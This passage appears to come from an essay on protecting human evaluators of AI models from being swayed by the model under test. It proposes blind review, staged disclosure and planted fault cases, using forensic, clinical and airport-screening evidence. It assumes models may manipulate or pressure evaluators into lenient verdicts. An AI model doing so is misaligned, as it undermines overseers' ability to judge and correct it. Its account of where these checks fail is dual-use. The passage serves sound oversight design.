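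A corrective debriefing should start from the model's specific claims and the evidence against them, because this form has the best experimental support. Someone who has not worked with the model could go through the evaluator's draft with her, ask what supports each conclusion, and show her any test results that contradict it. To protect her health, the trials support checking her for symptoms and offering treatment rather than requiring her to attend a session about her feelings. Any pressure she reports from the model is a useful lead for investigating it, but a lack of such reports is not evidence that the model behaved well.

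A company could test its corrective debriefing with a design from Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*. They gave people invented case studies linking risk-taking to success or failure as a firefighter, asked some of them to explain the link in writing, and then revealed that the cases were fictitious. The company could give evaluators invented transcripts that make a model look safe, have half of them write a report, and then reveal that the transcripts were invented. If those evaluators still rated the model as safer than colleagues who had never seen the transcripts did, the debriefing would not be good enough to rely on before a release.

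## Evidence on independent review and on testing the overseer

Debriefing is meant to repair the judgment of an evaluator whom a model may have influenced. A company can also get a second judgment from someone else, or test the evaluator with cases whose answers it already knows. Forensic laboratories and medical researchers have long used second judgments, and airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted cases.

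A second judgment is much more useful if the person giving it doesn't know the first. Suppose an evaluator wrongly passes 10% of seriously faulty models, and a colleague working alone has the same error rate. If they judge separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both pass a faulty model 1% of the time. If the colleague adopts the evaluator's conclusion in half of all cases and judges for herself in the rest, the figure rises to 5.5%, even though the report carries two signatures in both situations.

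### The fingerprint on the detonator bag

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose computers searched for similar prints. An FBI examiner matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and a supervisor agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed expert also confirmed the match, on the same day that Spanish police told the FBI the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody.

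The US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI’s Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes the verification rules of the time. An examiner could choose his own verifier and discuss the case with him. If the verifier declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could pick another without recording the refusal. The laboratory verified only matches, so the verifier knew from the request that the examiner had found a match.

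The inspector general found too little evidence to conclude that these rules had contributed to the mistake. The verifier had refused an interview and left no notes of his reasoning. The supervisor admitted that his high regard for the first examiner and the verifier had biased his review. But ten features of the print on the bag resembled Mayfield's, and a likeness that close might have misled even a verifier who knew nothing about the first examiner's answer.

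The inspector general also gave weight to the court's expert, who made the same mistake even though he had no FBI colleagues he might offend by disagreeing. His error is evidence against pressure as the explanation. It is weaker evidence against expectation, because the court had asked him to review the FBI's match, so he presumably knew its conclusion.

The investigation found a clearer fault in the first examination. Once the examiner found the ten similarities, he began to reason backward from Mayfield's print and saw nonexistent features in the murky parts of the other print. An evaluator could make the same mistake by reading a model's explanation of an odd result before reading the transcript.

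More than three weeks before the arrest, Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI replied two days later that it was "absolutely confident", without first finding out why the Spanish examiners disagreed. The inspector general recommended that in such disputes the laboratory learn the other side's reasons and give the prints to new examiners.

### Experts who reversed their own decisions

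Itiel Dror's experiments are more direct evidence that context can sway experts. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested within the next 12 months but didn't know when. A colleague gave each expert a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts were told to ignore this background and judge only the prints.

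In fact, each pair came from a criminal case in which the same expert had declared a match five years earlier. Three of the five experts now said that the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one again declared a match. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the experiment, confirmed that all five pairs were matches.

Because the experiment tested only five experts, the true share who would change their answer could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. It had no group that re-examined old prints without a misleading story, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the reversals. The story was also unusually strong, since the experts heard that the match was a famous mistake. A colleague's opinion about a transcript would probably have less effect.

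Dror and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which an emotional context made students more likely to see a match between fingerprints, but only when the prints were unclear. If the same is true of evaluators, a second reviewer's independence matters most for ambiguous transcripts.

Context does not always lead to more errors. In a later experiment on verification, fingerprint specialists who knew someone else's conclusions gave fewer definite answers, and fewer wrong ones, than a control group. A reviewer who knows the first verdict might therefore hedge instead of agreeing. Hedging would avoid some errors but give the company less information than a verdict of her own.

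### Revealing information in stages

After the Mayfield case, the FBI began requiring its examiners to finish analyzing the print from the crime scene, and record what they see, before they look at any suspect's print. If they notice something new during the comparison, they mark it on a second photograph so that the original record stays intact. Forensic scientists call this kind of staged disclosure sequential unmasking.

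The order in which examiners see evidence can affect even a preliminary judgment. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether a crime-scene print was good enough to use. Examiners were more inclined to judge it usable when they saw it beside a print from a different finger than when they saw it alone.

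The FBI also introduced blind verification for cases that depend on a single print, where it considered the risk of error highest. A supervisor gives an unmarked photograph of the print to an examiner on a different team, who doesn't know the first examiner's conclusion. The laboratory also sends some non-matching and inconclusive prints through the same process, so that verifiers can't guess the first conclusion just from being asked to check a print.

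Before the Mayfield case, verifiers almost never disagreed with the first examiner. By 2011, all the examiners whom the DOJ Office of the Inspector General interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements, and they said they felt free to disagree. Interviews can't show whether the laboratory makes fewer mistakes than it did. An AI company could count how often its second reviewers disagree with the first. If they never disagree over hundreds of verdicts, the second reviewers may be reviewing very little.

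### Blinded assessors in clinical trials

Medical researchers have compared blinded and unblinded judgments on a larger scale. In many clinical trials, an assessor rates how well each patient is doing. A blinded assessor does not know which patients received the treatment. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors to compare their ratings of the same outcome.

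*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combines such results. For yes-or-no outcomes that required judgment, unblinded assessors found odds ratios that were on average 0.64 times those found by blinded assessors. If blinded assessors found that a treatment reduced the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, unblinded assessors would report a reduction of about 49% (uncertainty range 23% to 66%). On rating scales, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* reports that earlier reviews found exaggerations of 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

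Blinding made almost no difference in analyses that combined outcomes requiring judgment with objective ones. A more recent review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, rates the evidence on the size of the effect as low certainty when it comes from comparisons between trials and moderate certainty when it comes from comparisons within a trial.

*Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* reports that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that unblinded assessors were too optimistic about patients who had received the treatment. An evaluator at an AI company who hopes a model will pass may be too generous in the same way.

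In these trials, blinding improved the kind of judgment needed to rate severity as low, medium or high. Checking whether a model's code broke into a test server doesn't require that judgment, because the server's records show what happened. A company with few reviewers should therefore have them check ratings and interpretations before recounting results that a script has already scored.

### How a fresh reviewer could work

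An AI company could combine these methods in a review with six steps.

1. The evaluator seals her verdict, ratings and reasons, and hands over her complete logs.
2. A coordinator selects the conversations on which her verdict depends and a random sample of the others, without marking which are which. He does not discuss them with the reviewer.
3. The reviewer reads what the model did, without its explanations of its own conduct. She rates each incident and writes down a verdict.
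4. She then reads the model's explanations and records any changes on a new form.
5. She reads the evaluator's factual notes on the model, such as which prompts it handles oddly, and again records any changes.
6. Finally, she opens the evaluator's verdict and compares it with her own.

The company should also send the reviewer some models that the evaluator failed. If she reviews only models that passed, she will know the evaluator's verdict before she starts. If the two still disagree at the end, a further test or a third reviewer is a better way to decide than a meeting that the more confident person wins.

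A transcript can also persuade, as the written messages in the conspiracy experiments did, so the reviewer rates the model's conduct before she reads its explanations. She then rates it again, and comparing the two sets of ratings would show how much the explanations moved her. The company would learn something important about the model if its explanations regularly led reviewers to play down faults that later tests confirmed.

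The company can't always withhold the model's arguments from reviewers, because a test for flattery or manipulation consists of what the model wrote. For these tests, it could adapt the rewritten-transcript check described earlier, giving one reviewer the original transcript and another a plain account of what the model was trying to get the user to do.

The other objection is that the reviewer knows too little about the model. The clinical trials don't resolve this, because a blinded assessor may know as much about the disease as her unblinded colleague and lack only the information that might bias her. The trials therefore support hiding the first verdict from a reviewer, but not choosing an inexperienced reviewer.

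The evaluator's notes give the reviewer some of the knowledge she is missing, in a form that others can check. Suppose she is alarmed that the model suddenly complied after nine refusals, and the evaluator has noted that the testing software crashed and sent a different prompt. She can look up the crash, lower her rating and record why. If the evaluator wrote only that the model "tends to do this and it's fine", the reviewer has no reason to change her rating.

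Even a perfect review of the logs can't reveal a fault that the evaluator never triggered. The FBI's database did not contain Daoud's prints, so further study of Mayfield's prints could at best have ruled him out. The reviewer should therefore be able to order new tests after recording her first verdict. A day of scripted tests would give her new evidence with little of the open conversation that might influence her. The evaluator may also work more carefully if she expects a review, as the Argentine loan officers did when they expected a successor.

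### False threats at airports

A fresh reviewer checks one verdict at a time. Testing the evaluator with planted cases could show whether her judgment has changed, which counting her hours with the model cannot do.

Many airports use a system called threat image projection. While a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, the system occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to one of them. She presses a button if she suspects a threat, and the system tells her at once whether it had planted one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports under European Union rules, a screener who catches too few of the planted images must retrain and pass a test before she resumes screening. The images also help keep screeners alert, because people are more likely to miss things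 they rarely see.

The largest of the studies, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), analyzed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. The airport had also run covert tests, sending people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items. In 1,184 of these tests, screeners who had caught more planted images were more likely to find the real item. The odds of finding it were almost 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the planted images.

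Scores based on few images were unreliable. Reliability here means the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability, with luck accounting for the rest. It took roughly 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. For decisions with consequences for an individual, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. They also found that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes when the number of images changes by a factor of k:

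new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the old reliability.

Cutting a test from 100 cases to 40 makes k equal to 0.4, which lowers a reliability of 0.7 to about 0.48. If the same held for evaluators, about half of the variation in their scores on 40 planted cases would be due to chance, which is too much for a company to rank them by those scores.

The planted images became less informative over the four years because the average screener was eventually catching more than 90% of them. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the images. Some images are easy to recognize. When Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to a bag. An AI company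 would probably get more convincing test cases by inserting a fault into a long, real conversation than by writing a short one.

Collecting scores also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that American airports had submitted incomplete data on planted images for six years, and that the responsible agency had not analyzed the data it did receive at the national level. The agency had also found that pass rates from one of its covert testing programs were probably too high.

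### Planted cases for evaluators

An AI company could plant transcripts among the conversations an evaluator reviews, some with a serious fault and others with odd but harmless behavior. For live testing, engineers could occasionally swap in a copy of the model trained to have a particular fault. Evaluators would consent in advance to unannounced tests, as Dror's experts did. The company would have to reveal the planted cases before the evaluator wrote her report, so that an invented fault never counted against the real model.

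The company has to be sure of the right answers. If they come from people who know the model less well than the evaluator does, she may be right when she disagrees. Faults with results anyone can verify are safer to use, such as the model deleting a file against instructions.

Suppose an evaluator catches 36 of 40 planted faults in her first week. After three months she reviews another 40 and catches 28. Her detection rate has fallen from 90% to 70%, a drop of 20 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

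√(0.9 × 0.1/40 + 0.7 × 0.3/40) ≈ 0.087,

or 8.7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so the true drop could be anywhere from about 3 to 37 points. She has probably become worse at catching these faults, but the change could be trivial or enormous.

If nothing about her had changed, a drop this large would still occur by chance about 2% of the time. A company that tested 40 evaluators could expect about one such result in every round, even if no model had influenced anyone. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, the company would need about 200 planted faults in each test.

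Hiding that many planted faults from an evaluator would be hard. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of bags had a planted image. At that rate, an evaluator would have to review almost 1,400 transcripts to encounter 40 planted faults, and about 6,900 to encounter 200. The company could plant faults more often, but she could then more easily guess that any fault she saw was a test.

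Even a real drop may not mean that the model has influenced her, because the second set of cases may have been harder. The company can guard against this by drawing both sets at random from the same pool, and by also giving the later set to an evaluator who has never worked with the model. If that evaluator also catches about 28, harder cases are the likely explanation.

Boredom is another possibility, though the evidence from real workplaces is thin. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts only four real-world studies of whether attention declines during monitoring work. Of the two on radar operators, one found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes and the other found none. To distinguish boredom from attachment, the company should also plant the same kinds of fault in transcripts from other models. A bored evaluator would probably miss faults in every model's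 transcripts, while one attached to a particular model would miss them mainly in that model's.

The harmless cases help separate leniency from inattention. Suppose that in the first week she wrongly flagged 8 of 40 harmless transcripts as faulty. If she flags only 2 of 40 after three months, she is flagging fewer transcripts of both kinds. Psychologists measure the ability to tell two kinds of case apart by converting the rate of flags for each kind to a position on a bell curve and subtracting one position from the other. By that measure her ability has hardly changed (2.1 before and 2.2 after), so she has raised her threshold for calling something a fault. If she still flags 8, the measure falls from 2.1 to 1.4, so she has become worse at telling faults from harmless behavior. The airport study could not make this distinction because it had no usable data on false alarms.

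| Likely cause of the drop | Faults caught in other models' transcripts | Harmless cases she flags | A newcomer's score on the later cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency toward this model | Unchanged | Fewer, for this model | About 36 |
| Getting used to faults in general | Fewer | Fewer | About 36 |
| Boredom or tiredness | Fewer | As many or more | About 36 |
| Harder cases | Fewer, if those are harder too | Could go either way | About 28 |

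With 40 cases of each kind, these patterns would often be too weak to detect in one person. The company could detect them more easily by pooling results from all its evaluators, and the pooled results would also show whether scores tend to fall as hours of contact increase. If one evaluator's score drops from 36 to 28, that is a good reason to send her current verdict to a fresh reviewer and to test her again.

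A steady score does not prove that her judgment is intact. She may have become better at spotting planted cases while growing more lenient about real ones, and the two changes could cancel out. She could also catch all 40 faults but call each one minor. The company should ask her to rate how serious each planted fault is and compare her ratings with those she gave in her first week.
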